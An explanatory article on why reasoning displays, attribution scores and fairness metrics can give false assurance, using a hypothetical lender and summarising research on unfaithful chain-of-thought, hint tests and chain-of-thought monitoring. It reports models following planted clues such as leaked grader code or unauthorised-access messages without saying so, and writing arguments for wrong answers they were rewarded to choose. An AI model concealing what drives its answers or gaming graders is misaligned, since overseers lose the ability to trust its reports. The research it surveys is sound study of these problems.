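# False Assurance from AI Reasoning Displays, Explanation Tools and Fairness Metrics

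## What do reasoning displays, explanation tools and fairness metrics claim to show?

Banks, employers and public agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to help decide who gets a loan, an interview or a benefit. Most of these systems are too complicated for anyone to tell from their internal workings why they made a decision, so people judge them by indirect evidence. A language model, an AI system that produces text, can write out its reasoning before it answers. Separate software can estimate how much each fact about a person contributed to the outcome. An auditor can compare how often the system decides in favour of different groups, such as men and women.

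A good result on one of these checks is sometimes strong evidence and sometimes nearly worthless. *False assurance* occurs when passing a check raises confidence in a system more than the evidence warrants. Sometimes this is deliberate, as in *fairwashing*, which means making an unfair model appear fair through a misleading explanation or audit sample. It can also happen without deception, when a check measures one thing accurately but its reader thinks it measured something else.

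A hypothetical lender uses a language model to screen loan applications. One applicant earns $4,000 a month, pays $1,720 a month on existing debts, has held the same job for six years and asks for $15,000. The model estimates her probability of default (failing to repay) at 48%, and the lender declines anyone above 40%.

### The reasoning the model writes

Before giving its answer, the model writes that the applicant's existing debts take 43% of her income and leave little room for another payment. It then writes that her six years in one job count in her favour but do not make up for the debts, and that the lender should decline. The step-by-step text a language model writes before its answer is called a *chain of thought*. The loan officer may see all of it or only a summary. The reasoning text a user sees, whether raw or summarised, is called a *reasoning display*.

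Read strictly, the text establishes only that its figures are right and that its conclusion is reasonable given those figures. The loan officer will be tempted to infer also that the debts caused the model to reject the application, and that it would have rejected anyone else with the same finances.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) show how that inference can fail. They gave Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, two loan applications that differed only in one sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation. The model rejected one and approved the other. Neither chain of thought mentions religion as a reason. Both discuss the same debt-to-income ratio, which is an insurmountable concern in one and outweighed by good credit in the other.

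Two inputs that are identical except for one attribute form a *counterfactual pair*. A different decision within a single pair could be noise, since a language model does not always give the same answer twice. But across 2,500 applications, the model approved the minority-religion version 3.7 percentage points more often, a gap far too consistent to be chance. Where the decisions differed, only 12.4% of the responses cited religion as a factor. A factor that changes a model's decisions without being mentioned in its reasoning is an *unverbalized bias*. "Bias" here means a systematic shift, whether or not it is unfair.

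Researchers also look for such gaps with a *hint test*, which slips a clue into a question and checks whether the chain of thought mentions the clue when the model follows it. On a hard enough task, the model may be unable to reach its answer without a chain of thought. But Arcuschin and colleagues point out that text the model needs may still leave out some of what went into the answer.

### The scores an explanation tool produces

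The lender now runs an explanation tool on the same decision and gets four numbers:

| Feature | Attribution score |
|---|---|
| Debt payments as a share of income | +0.21 |
| Size of the loan | +0.09 |
| Years in current job | −0.06 |
| Postcode | +0.02 |

An *attribution score* is a number that represents how much one input feature contributed to one output. Here a plus sign means the feature raised the estimated risk. The scores add up to 0.26, the gap between this applicant's estimated risk of 48% and the model's average of 22%.

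The scores add up this way in SHAP, one of the two best-known tools. SHAP starts from typical values taken from other applicants, fills in this applicant's details one at a time, in many orders, and averages the change each detail makes to the model's output. The other tool, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of the application, runs the model on each, fits a simple linear formula to the outputs, and uses the formula's weights as the scores.

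Both give a *post-hoc explanation*, an account of a decision that the model or a separate tool produces after the decision is made. If the loan officer asks the language model afterwards why it declined the applicant, its reply is also a post-hoc explanation. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report for the US standards institute NIST, notes that such tools often need no knowledge of a system's internals, provided they can query it with chosen inputs. This makes them convenient, but it also means they measure only how the output responds to the particular input changes the tool makes.

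A factor with a low score can still affect a decision through another input. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, built a default-prediction model on a public set of 32,581 loan applications and scored its seventeen inputs with SHAP. Whether the applicant had defaulted before ranked sixteenth. But the loan's grade, an internal rating that depends on credit history, ranked second, so past defaults also affect the decision through the grade. A letter to the applicant based on these scores would describe the model accurately but give a misleading account of the decision, because it would leave out past defaults.

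The feature ranking also depends on the tool. SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features on this model, but LIME's top feature ranked eleventh under SHAP.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

The standard vocabulary for these problems comes from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). An explanation is *plausible* if people find it convincing, and *faithful* if it reports what produced the output. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation is the model's actual reasoning. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case, because the judge has no cue to distrust it.

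Pratama and Tseng found an explanation of this sort in their own system, which used a small language model to turn attribution scores into a few sentences for a loan officer. One applicant, aged 34, wanted to borrow $92,000, a full year's income, for a business venture. According to the scores, the size of the loan was by far the largest source of risk, but the generated text never mentions it. The text attributes the risk to the applicant's age, income, housing and venture plans, although by the scores age, income and the venture had lowered it. The text reads well and would probably get past a busy reviewer. Pratama and Tseng note that this is one audited case and gives no failure rate. The scores are also only estimates of what the underlying model did.

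An explanation can be faithful to how a model reached its decision even when the decision is wrong. Phillips and colleagues distinguish the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of a decision, and *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) observes that a language model can give a wrong answer along with a faithful account of how it got there. Suppose the lender's model has learned to predict that self-employed people will not repay. It declines a self-employed baker who would have repaid, and gives self-employment as the reason. This explanation is faithful, and it is useful because it exposes the mistake, but only to a reader who does not take "faithful" to mean "correct".

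*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility as a property an explanation can have whether or not the model was right and whether or not the explanation is faithful, so plausibility doesn't help settle either question. Plausibility is easier to measure than faithfulness because researchers can ask people what they find convincing or compare the explanation with one that a person wrote. Researchers can't observe faithfulness directly, so they use indirect tests that rest on different assumptions. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on the subject, the results can vary from one task or model to another. Explanations that persuade people of wrong answers are a separate, well-studied problem.

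### Approval rates and other group comparisons

The lender's last check covers many decisions at once. An auditor takes 100 past applicants from each of two groups, A and B, and sorts them into a *confusion matrix*, a table that compares the model's predictions with what was true. A "positive" here means that the model predicts default and the lender declines the application, so a false positive is an applicant who was turned down but would have repaid.

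| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Declined, would have defaulted (true positive, TP) | 12 | 21 |
| Declined, would have repaid (false positive, FP) | 8 | 14 |
| Approved, defaulted (false negative, FN) | 8 | 9 |
| Approved, repaid (true negative, TN) | 72 | 56 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

Every fairness metric that matters here comes out of these eight counts.

| Metric | Formula | Group A | Group B |
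|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate (approvals) | (TN + FN) / total | 80% | 65% |
| Impact ratio | group's selection rate / highest selection rate | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 8/80 = 10% | 14/70 = 20% |
| False discovery rate | FP / (FP + TP) | 8/20 = 40% | 14/35 = 40% |
| False positive share | FP / total | 8% | 14% |

The *selection rate* is the share of a group that receives a given decision. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* (2023) requires employers to audit hiring software every year. It gives an example in which 100 Hispanic women apply and 40 get an interview, a selection rate of 40%. The *impact ratio* is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. The rule requires employers to publish this ratio but sets no minimum for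 it.

The usual pass mark is 0.8, from the "four-fifths rule" in the US Code of Federal Regulations (2024). The rule is part of federal guidelines on hiring, not lending. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines adopt an unconstitutional reading of civil rights law. *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance 'Gray Area'* (Maurer, 2026) reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has proposed rescinding them. The experts in the article still advise employers to keep analysing their selection rates.

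The remaining metrics all count good applicants whom the lender flagged and turned away, but each divides that count by a different total. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that has examined several welfare-fraud models, sets out the formulas and the question behind each. The *false positive rate* is the share of creditworthy applicants who are flagged, which would matter to those applicants. The *false discovery rate* is the share of flagged applicants who were flagged wrongly, which matters to a loan officer deciding how far to trust a flag. The *false positive share* is the share of a whole group that is wrongly flagged, which shows how heavily the mistakes fall on that group overall.

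The lender's model passes the four-fifths test with an impact ratio of 0.81, but this does not show that it treats the two groups alike. It turns away 20% of creditworthy applicants from group B and 10% of those from group A, even though a flag is wrong equally often in both groups. Fairness metrics can conflict in this way as a matter of arithmetic. The impact ratio also depends on the choice to compare approval rates. Dividing the lower refusal rate by the higher (20% by 35%) gives 0.57.

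A lender does not normally find out whether the people it declined would have repaid, so in real cases the top two rows of the matrix are estimates. Selection rates can be calculated without knowing this, but they still require a record of who belongs to which group. Pratama and Tseng's credit model passed their test for gaps in error rates between groups, at 0.064 against a limit of 0.10. But the data had no field for race or gender, so the test used groups such as high earners and people with low debts. Pratama and Tseng warn that passing it does not show whether the model discriminates on protected characteristics.

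The result can also depend on how the lender formats the application. *Accept or Deny?* (Azime, Kanubala and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on loan data from Ghana, Germany and the United States, and found that the format used to convert the same table into text significantly changed how fair the decisions were.

### What a passed check proves

Passing a check is evidence that a system is sound only if unsound systems pass less often than sound ones. The less often unsound systems pass compared with sound ones, the stronger the evidence.

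Suppose that 10% of lending models have some serious flaw, that 95% of sound models pass a certain check, and that 80% of flawed models pass it as well. Out of 1,000 models, 900 are sound and 855 of those pass. The other 100 are flawed and 80 of those pass. So 935 models pass, and the chance that one of them is flawed is

P(flawed | pass) = (0.80 × 0.10) / (0.80 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.90) = 0.08 / 0.935 ≈ 8.6%.

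Before the check the chance was 10%. The pass has barely moved it.

The strength of a pass as evidence depends on the ratio of the two pass rates, 80% for flawed models to 95% for sound ones, not on the 95% alone. If flawed models also passed 95% of the time, a pass would not change the chance of a flaw. If only 5% of them passed, a pass would lower that chance to about 0.6%. Adding more weak checks lowers it slowly. Passing ten like the one above would still leave a chance of about 2%, even if their errors were completely independent. A failure is more informative here, since 20 flawed models and 45 sound ones fail, so a model that fails has a 31% chance of being flawed.

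A model with the religious bias that Arcuschin and colleagues measured would usually pass all three of the invented lender's checks, about as easily as a model without it. The bias would seldom appear in the written reasoning. The attribution tool could show it only if religion were among the features it scored. And if the lender approved 65% of applicants from one religious group and 3.7 percentage points fewer from another, the impact ratio would be 0.94, well above the 0.8 threshold.

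The pass rates in the worked example are made up, but researchers can measure how well a real check separates good cases from bad. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) did this for explanations that language models write when a set of rules denies someone's request. In one case, a family applying for public housing had assets over the $100,000 limit and also owned a home fit to live in. Either fact alone barred them. The model's explanation correctly gave the assets as a ground for the denial but left out the home. A family that acted on that explanation and applied again would be denied again because of the home.

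Arunkumar V studied whether checking that an explanation names a real ground for a denial can detect explanations that would not help the person who acts on them. The result is given as an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen useful explanation scores higher than a randomly chosen useless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. When a single rule blocked the request, the check separated the two well, scoring 0.93 for the smaller models. When several rules each blocked it, the score over all twenty models was 0.49. Of 17,859 explanations that gave at least one ground in full, 37% would have left the person denied. Language models acting as judges did no better when asked whether the stated reasons were correct, and they passed nearly everything. A strong judge could tell the difference when asked whether acting on the explanation would work.

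## Does a model's written reasoning say what produced its answer?

In the hint test, researchers plant a clue and compare the model's chain of thought with it. If the model changes its answer to match the clue, the clue very probably helped produce the new answer.

### How the hint test works

The experimenter asks a multiple-choice question, and suppose the model answers D. The experimenter then asks it again with a clue added, such as a line stating that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the experimenter checks whether the new chain of thought mentions the professor. The experimenter excludes runs in which the model stays with D, because they don't show whether it would disclose a clue it had followed. The score is the share of answers that switched to match the clue whose chain of thought reports the clue.

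A second language model, the judge, usually does the searching. A keyword search would take less compute, but it would credit a chain of thought that mentions the professor only in passing when something else determined the answer.

The method comes from *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin and colleagues, 2023). *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. Turpin's team arranged the options in a prompt so that the right answer was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that position even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks. Their chains of thought never mentioned the position and argued in detail for the wrong answers. In *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* (CoT means chain of thought), a critic of this literature accepts that the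 experiment counts against the simplest account, in which the question produces the reasoning and the reasoning alone produces the answer.

The score needs a correction because a model's answers vary a little even without a clue, and the test would otherwise penalise the model for not mentioning clues it hadn't used. Suppose that over 100 questions a model switches to the hinted option 40 times and to each of the two other new options 5 times. The clue doesn't explain the switches to the other two options, so about 5 of the 40 switches to the hinted option are probably noise too. If 14 of the 40 chains of thought mention the clue, the raw score is 14/40, or 35%, and the corrected score is 14/35, or 40%.

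This assumes that answer changes not caused by the clue are spread evenly over the options, which they often aren't. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), the evaluation group METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 198 hard science questions twice, with no clue either time. The model got 52 wrong on the first attempt and answered 16 of those correctly on the second. So when a clue points to the correct answer, some of the changes that seem to follow it are only better second attempts, and the reasoning is right not to mention the clue.

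### The 2025 results for Claude and DeepSeek

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to two reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. The clues, some right and some wrong, included the professor's opinion, made-up metadata containing the answer, and a message telling the model that it had gained unauthorised access to the system and giving it the correct option.

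Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the clues it had used 25% of the time, and R1, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, did so 39% of the time. For the group of clues that included the unauthorised access, the figures were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. The chains of thought that left the clue out were on average substantially longer than those that included it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

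The team also tried to fix the problem by training Claude to make more use of its reasoning on hard maths and coding problems. Claude mentioned clues more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In a further experiment, the team rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a clue pointed to. The models learned to do this in over 99% of cases, but in most of the test scenarios they mentioned the clue less than 2% of the time. They often wrote an argument for the wrong answer.

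Anthropic notes that the tests were limited to quizzes with planted clues and models from only two developers, and that the questions were easy enough for the models to answer without a chain of thought. This last limitation mattered most in the later debate.

These scores are low, but they are higher than those of older kinds of model. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that reasoning models mention clues far more often than models without reasoning training. Barez and colleagues give the study's figures as 59% for R1 and 7% for V3, DeepSeek's ordinary model.

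### Thirty models in August 2026

A replication in August 2026 ran the test on ten Claude models, ten GPT models, four Google Gemini models and six models with public weights. Its results contradict an earlier claim by Anthropic about its newer models. In May 2025, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Opus 4 (the document a developer publishes about a model's testing) that the model used clues much less than earlier ones, "and in some settings essentially not at all". By September, in the card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic described the results of such tests as not meaningful because recent models no longer regularly misbehaved in the way the tests required.

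In the replication, all ten Claude models still changed their answers to match clues. The newer models did this less often than the older ones, but much more than "essentially not at all". Fabien Roger, an Anthropic researcher, had pointed out the mistake himself. The setting makes a large difference, though. On hard maths problems without answer options, METR found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of the clues more than 85% of the time.

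The kind of clue matters too. Among clues that pointed to a wrong answer, a snippet of code that looked like the quiz's leaked grading program swayed Claude Sonnet 4.5 by far the most. A black square next to the chosen option, first in ten worked examples and then in the real question, swayed it on 24% of eligible questions. A user saying what they thought the answer was had almost no effect.

All the models followed correct clues more often than wrong ones, and they were less likely to mention the correct ones. The median gap in disclosure was 34 percentage points.

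The replication tested two innocent explanations for this gap. The first is that a model given a correct clue can also reach the answer by valid reasoning, so the judge may not be able to tell whether the chain of thought depended on the clue. When the replication counted any mention of the clue, whether or not the answer depended on it, the median gap fell to about 21 points. The second is the second-try problem that METR had found. When a model had got a question wrong without a clue, the replication repeated the question, still without a clue, for a total of five attempts, and discarded it if the model ever got it right. This removed about 41% of these questions and left a gap of 19 points. The gap remained in all thirty models under each check, though applying both at once might shrink it further.

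*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites an earlier experiment by Cornish and Rogers with a similar result. R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. This is a problem for anyone who uses written reasoning to decide whether to trust a system, because people tend to gain confidence from the cases a system gets right, and in those cases the reasoning was most likely to leave out the hint.

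GPT-5 mentioned the clues it followed fairly often, but OpenAI's newest GPT-5.6 models rarely did, and less often than any other recent models. Wrong clues still influenced their answers more than those of most models in the test. The judge saw only summaries of the reasoning from every GPT and Gemini model and the newest Claude models, so the full text may have included some of the missing clues.

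The replication also has weaknesses. A correct clue counts only when the model got the question wrong without it, and strong models get few questions wrong, so most correct-clue results rest on at most a few dozen questions per model. A human devised nearly all the experiments, but an automated research system ran them and wrote the judge's instructions. The system at first left out one of the two question sets, and its first draft of the instructions pushed the judge towards calling a chain of thought unfaithful when in doubt. Correcting that draft usually changed the results by less than one percentage point. The researcher in charge was about 85% confident that all the basic conclusions were accurate.

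### How much depends on the judge

The replication could not reproduce Chen's result for R1. The model followed wrong clues far less often than Chen's team had reported and mentioned them far more often. A sample of the questions run through a second hosting company showed the same pattern.

Some of the difference seems to come from the judge. Claude Opus 4.8, which judged the main results, rated R1 much more faithful than Claude 3 Opus did on the same transcripts. Claude 3 Opus, an older model from nearer the time of Chen's study, came close to Chen's number.

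One transcript shows how two judges can disagree. The question concerns an 87-year-old woman who understands her condition and refuses insulin. The clue is a piece of code that gives B as the right answer, which is to ask a court to appoint a guardian. R1 repeatedly concludes that the hospital should respect her refusal, which is option C. But it keeps returning to the code, remarks that it shouldn't rely on it, and near the end writes that it will go with B because the code gives that answer. It then wavers back to C before finally answering B. Claude Opus 4.8 classed the reasoning as faithful because R1 cites the code and then gives the answer it indicates. Claude 3 Opus classed it as unfaithful because R1 argues against using the code. Both verdicts are defensible. The text R1 wrote after this reasoning is much less ambiguous, because it argues smoothly for a guardian and never mentions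 the code.

Young measured the judge's influence on a larger scale. He tested twelve open-weight reasoning models (models that anyone can download) on 498 questions with six kinds of wrong clue. In 10,276 cases the model changed its answer to match. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, the models mentioned the clue in 69.7% of these cases. A second method, which searched for telltale phrases and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three models, gave 82.6%. For some kinds of clue the two methods were much further apart:

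| What the clue claimed | Mentioned, by Claude Sonnet 4's judgement | Mentioned, by phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An expert believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

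The scoring method also changes which model ranks highest. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, scores range from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and Qwen3.5-27B is seventh at 68.3%. Under the other method, Qwen3.5-27B is first at 98.9%. A buyer's choice of a model for its open reasoning could therefore depend on how the judge defines "mention".

Young's main disclosure rate for R1 was 74.8%, so three studies have put the same model at 39%, 59% and 75%. He suggests that his clues were more explicit than Chen's, that the hosted model may have changed, and that his judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement. His clues also all pointed to wrong answers, and the replication found that models were more likely to mention such clues. A disclosure rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which clues and which judge produced it. Still, every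 model in these studies left out some of the clues that changed its answers.

Young also used a rougher keyword count to compare the chain of thought with the answer the user sees. On average, 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the clue, compared with 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young takes this to mean that models suppress the acknowledgement, but the gap could also arise because final answers are usually short and leave out most of the reasoning. In either case, a loan officer who sees only an answer that omits the clue can't tell that the chain of thought mentioned it.

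### Is an omission the same as unfaithfulness?

Researchers disagree about how much a missing clue proves. Barez and colleagues hold that a faithful explanation must identify all the causally important factors and correctly describe how they led to the decision. They require each written step to be causally relevant, so a step fails if replacing it with its opposite leaves the answer unchanged. The answer must depend on the written reasoning, not on something hidden behind it, and the reasoning must disclose every critical cause. They also require logical soundness, but less strictly, because a model may really have reasoned badly.

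In one example, a model works out the sides of a right triangle as 5, 12 and 13 cm and adds them to get a perimeter of 30 cm. If the prompt also contains a false statement that the sides add up to 32, the model may write the same steps but copy 32 as its answer without mentioning the statement, so the written steps didn't produce the answer.

Barez and colleagues worry because other work relies on models' written reasoning. They used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers about chains of thought, and found that 21.7% had methods or safety arguments that would fail if the reasoning did not reflect the model's computation. The same was true of 14 of the 35 medical papers. The first version of their article, *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), counted 244 of the 1,000 papers as treating the chain of thought as a way to make models interpretable.

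Zaman and Srivastava (2026), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that the hint test confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness. Any readable account of a model's internal process has to leave a great deal out, and what it does say may still be true even if it omits the hint. They first reproduced the usual result on three small models, where at least 80% of the chains of thought behind hint-following answers did not mention the hint. They then tested these chains in other ways.

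One test replaces the whole chain of thought with three dots. If the answer changes, the text contributed to the original answer. More than 20% of the failures passed this test in many settings, and up to 60% did in the best one. With two larger models, up to 72% passed when the clue was a pattern of black squares, but almost none did when the clue was in the metadata, except with one model on one set of questions. Another test alters the model so that it unlearns a single written step, then checks whether its answer changes. For one of the small models, at least half of the chains of thought that could be tested this way contained a step that mattered.

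Their most informative experiment separates two routes by which a clue can affect an answer. It may act on the answer directly, or it may change the reasoning, which then changes the answer. Let *p* be the probability the model gives to the hinted answer, "old reasoning" the chain of thought it wrote without the clue, and "new reasoning" the one it wrote with the clue. Then, averaging over questions,

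direct effect = *p*(question with clue, old reasoning) − *p*(question, old reasoning)

indirect effect = *p*(question, new reasoning) − *p*(question, old reasoning)

The second line takes reasoning the model wrote under the clue's influence and attaches it to the question without the clue. When the clue was a professor's opinion, the indirect effect differed reliably from zero for all three small models on all three question sets, even though none of this reasoning mentioned the professor.

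So Zaman and Srivastava are right that reasoning which omits the clue often helps produce the answer. This is only limited reassurance, because the reasoning can still conceal where the answer came from. Suppose a model argues for C because a professor favours C, doesn't mention the professor, and then answers C partly because of its own argument. A chain of thought that gives an applicant's debts as the reason for refusing a loan, when the applicant's religion was the deciding factor, could pass the same tests.

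Another of their figures needs more caution. They found that when a model gets more attempts, the chance that at least one chain of thought mentions the clue rises to as much as 90%. If *c* out of *n* sampled responses mention it, the chance of finding a mention among *k* of them is

faithful@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. With the professor's opinion as the clue, one small model came close to 0.9 at 16 attempts. The other two stayed below 0.5, and with the other two kinds of clue the extra attempts hardly helped any of the three.

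Zaman and Srivastava read the rise as a sign that the models had the clue in their reasoning all along but didn't always write it down. But this kind of measure rises with more attempts whenever a model mentions the clue some of the time. A model that mentions the clue in 13% of its responses would score 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 0.89, at 16 attempts. A loan officer who sees one response from that model would have a 13% chance of seeing the clue mentioned.

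The judge was also unreliable. Zaman and Srivastava report that only 36% of the chains of thought it marked as mentioning the clue did so, and that it found only 31% of the true mentions. They repeated the three-dots and unlearning tests on chains of thought containing none of the clue's words, and the findings from those tests held. This check doesn't rule out error in the 90% figure, for which the judge had sixteen chances to report a mention that wasn't there.

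The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that all written reasoning is faithful. Barez and colleagues agree that a chain of thought need not record every internal computation, and they acknowledge the warning that hint tests can overstate the problem, but they consider any notable amount of unfaithfulness dangerous. Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether a chain of thought must be complete to count as faithful. If a chain of thought gives debt as a reason, that is some evidence that debt played a part. But a lender who reads it to rule out discrimination is relying on what it leaves out, and the absence of any mention of religion is very poor evidence that religion played no part.

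### Tasks that need written reasoning

The best case for trusting a chain of thought comes from tasks that a model can't do without one. The clues in Chen's study were simple enough for a model to understand without writing anything. METR kept the basic design but made many of the clues hard to decode. In one, a note on a code change gives the answer as 4,002 plus the number of characters in a line of Latin, so the model has to count the characters and add to reach 4,056. METR also replaced the multiple-choice questions with maths problems that each model had failed in all ten attempts, which made a lucky guess very unlikely.

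METR wrote 131 clues and used them to test Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B. It collected 21,272 runs in which the model could not have used the clue without written reasoning. METR found only three in which the model plausibly left out both its main steps and any mention of the clue, and it isn't certain of those.

This result uses a looser standard than Chen's. A chain of thought that works through the Latin and the addition meets it, even if the text gives a false source for the sum, such as a dream. When METR required the text to acknowledge the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even on complex clues. The looser standard is often enough for someone trying to catch a model cheating, because the odd calculation is visible in the text.

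METR then tested whether another model could tell from the chain of thought that a clue had been used, without seeing the clue. This detector flagged 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and cleared 96.2% of those that didn't. If the chance that a run used a clue were 10%, a clean result would lower it to about 0.08%, whereas a pass in the lending example above lowered the chance of a flaw only from 10% to 8.6%. A flag would be weaker evidence if clue use were rare. If one run in a thousand used a clue, the detector would raise about 38 false alarms for each real case.

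These rates may not carry over to ordinary use. METR had to instruct the models to use the clues, because otherwise they mostly ignored them, and the runs with and without clues used different prompts. The detector also did well on very easy clues, which the reasoning often didn't mention. This is probably because a correct answer to a very hard maths problem looks suspicious without proper working, whereas a loan refusal that cites the applicant's debts would look normal even if something else had produced it.

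METR's result is compatible with Anthropic's finding, in Chen's study, that models mentioned clues less often on harder questions. The clues in that study stayed just as easy to read when the questions got harder, whereas METR made the clues themselves harder. Whether a model mentions a hidden factor seems to depend on whether it has to work that factor out, however difficult the rest of the task is.

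METR presents its findings as evidence that developers might be able to monitor models through their reasoning, but accepts that not everything in that reasoning should be taken at face value. It expects complex misconduct, such as planning sabotage, to show up in the text. It doesn't expect the same of simple influences, such as a model taking a protected characteristic into account when it reviews a CV. A model can notice a name or a religious affiliation without having to work anything out. So the strongest evidence in favour of written reasoning doesn't cover the lender's main worry.

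Models can also do a growing range of tasks without writing out their reasoning. In June 2026 Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which covers 14 models from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5 and 43 sets of test questions. The researchers stopped each model from writing any reasoning before its answer and compared its results with the time people need for the same questions. GPT-5.5 correctly answered about half of the questions that take a person roughly three minutes. The length of question that models can answer at this rate has doubled about every year since 2019, so a task that requires written reasoning today may not require it in a year or two.

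## Why can displayed reasoning leave out what mattered?

Models often write out reasoning for questions they could answer without it. The answer may then depend little on the written reasoning, which can leave out whatever produced the answer.

### Reasoning that comes after the answer

Early experiments changed a model's written reasoning to see whether its answer depended on it. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short, added errors to them or reworded them, and then had the model answer. Young (2026) recounts in *Why Models Know But Don't Say* that models could still reach correct answers after these changes, which suggested that some written reasoning justifies an answer the model would have given anyway.

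Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, measured when the answer becomes fixed in two large open-weight models, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. They tried to predict the final answer at many points in each chain of thought, using three methods. First, they trained a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts the answer from the model's internal activity at that point. Second, they forced an answer by cutting off the text and making the model answer immediately. Third, they used another language model as a monitor, which read only the text so far and named the answer the text had reached, if there was one.

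On exam questions that mostly test recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, and the monitor caught up much later. On graduate-level science questions, all three started near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues scored the mismatch by comparing how fast the probe's and monitor's accuracy rose over the course of the text, with zero meaning they rose at the same rate. R1's mismatch was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the harder science questions. GPT-OSS-120B's also shrank, but only from 0.435 to 0.227.

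One recall question was about the meaning of the term "New World Order". The probe gave over 90% to option B before R1 wrote anything. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's prediction did not change.

Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning "performative", which suggests a pretence that the evidence doesn't establish. Someone who is fairly sure of an answer may still check the alternatives in case they have made a mistake. When the researchers stopped R1 as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence, they cut 68% of the text on the recall questions and kept 97% of the accuracy, so the text they cut had contributed only a little to accuracy.

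Some of what R1 wrote also tracked real uncertainty. In 215 of 522 chains of thought on recall questions, the probe's confidence started at 90% or more and never dropped below that. Reconsiderations, sudden realisations and backtracking made up 2.0% of the steps in those texts and 4.5% in the rest. In one example, R1 was working out what a line of code would print and leaned towards an answer based on an old version of Python. At step 38 it wrote that the question specified a newer version, and the answer in the text and the probe's answer changed at about the same time. Across the whole sample, though, written changes of mind sometimes followed internal ones, sometimes preceded them and often showed no clear relation to them.

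Among versions of R1 from 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), the probe could generally detect the answer earlier in the larger models. A large model may simply recall an answer that a small model has to work out.

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, looked at individual steps. They put an error into one step, deleted everything after it, and measured how much this weakened the model's preference for the right answer:

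effect of the error = 100 × (*m* with intact reasoning − *m* with corrupted reasoning) / |*m* with intact reasoning|

Here *m* is the margin by which the model favours the right answer over the best wrong one. A score of 100 means that the error reduced this margin to zero, 0 means that the error had no effect on it, and a negative score means that the error increased it.

Small models from Meta and DeepSeek both scored above 96 on arithmetic word problems, which means their answers depended heavily on their written reasoning. On logic puzzles, the Meta model scored 84 and the DeepSeek model 21. Google's Gemma-2-9B scored −52.5 on the puzzles, although it got 99% of them right. Its written logic was hindering it, but a reader who saw only correct steps followed by correct answers would have had no reason to suspect this.

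In all three models, the effect of an error peaked 70–85% of the way through the reasoning and then declined. Ye and colleagues interpret the remaining text as formatting for a conclusion the model has already reached. Such text is fairly harmless if it only restates the result. The study is small, with 100 questions per task and no model above nine billion parameters.

Other evidence limits how far these findings extend. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) found that on maths and logic problems, a probe tended to predict the final answer confidently only near the end of the text. Models seem to commit to an answer early mainly on questions that are easy for them. None of these studies tested loan decisions. A yes-or-no judgement on a one-page application may be closer to recall than to a long derivation. If so, the lender's model could in effect have decided before it wrote anything about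 the applicant's debts.

### Small pushes at every step

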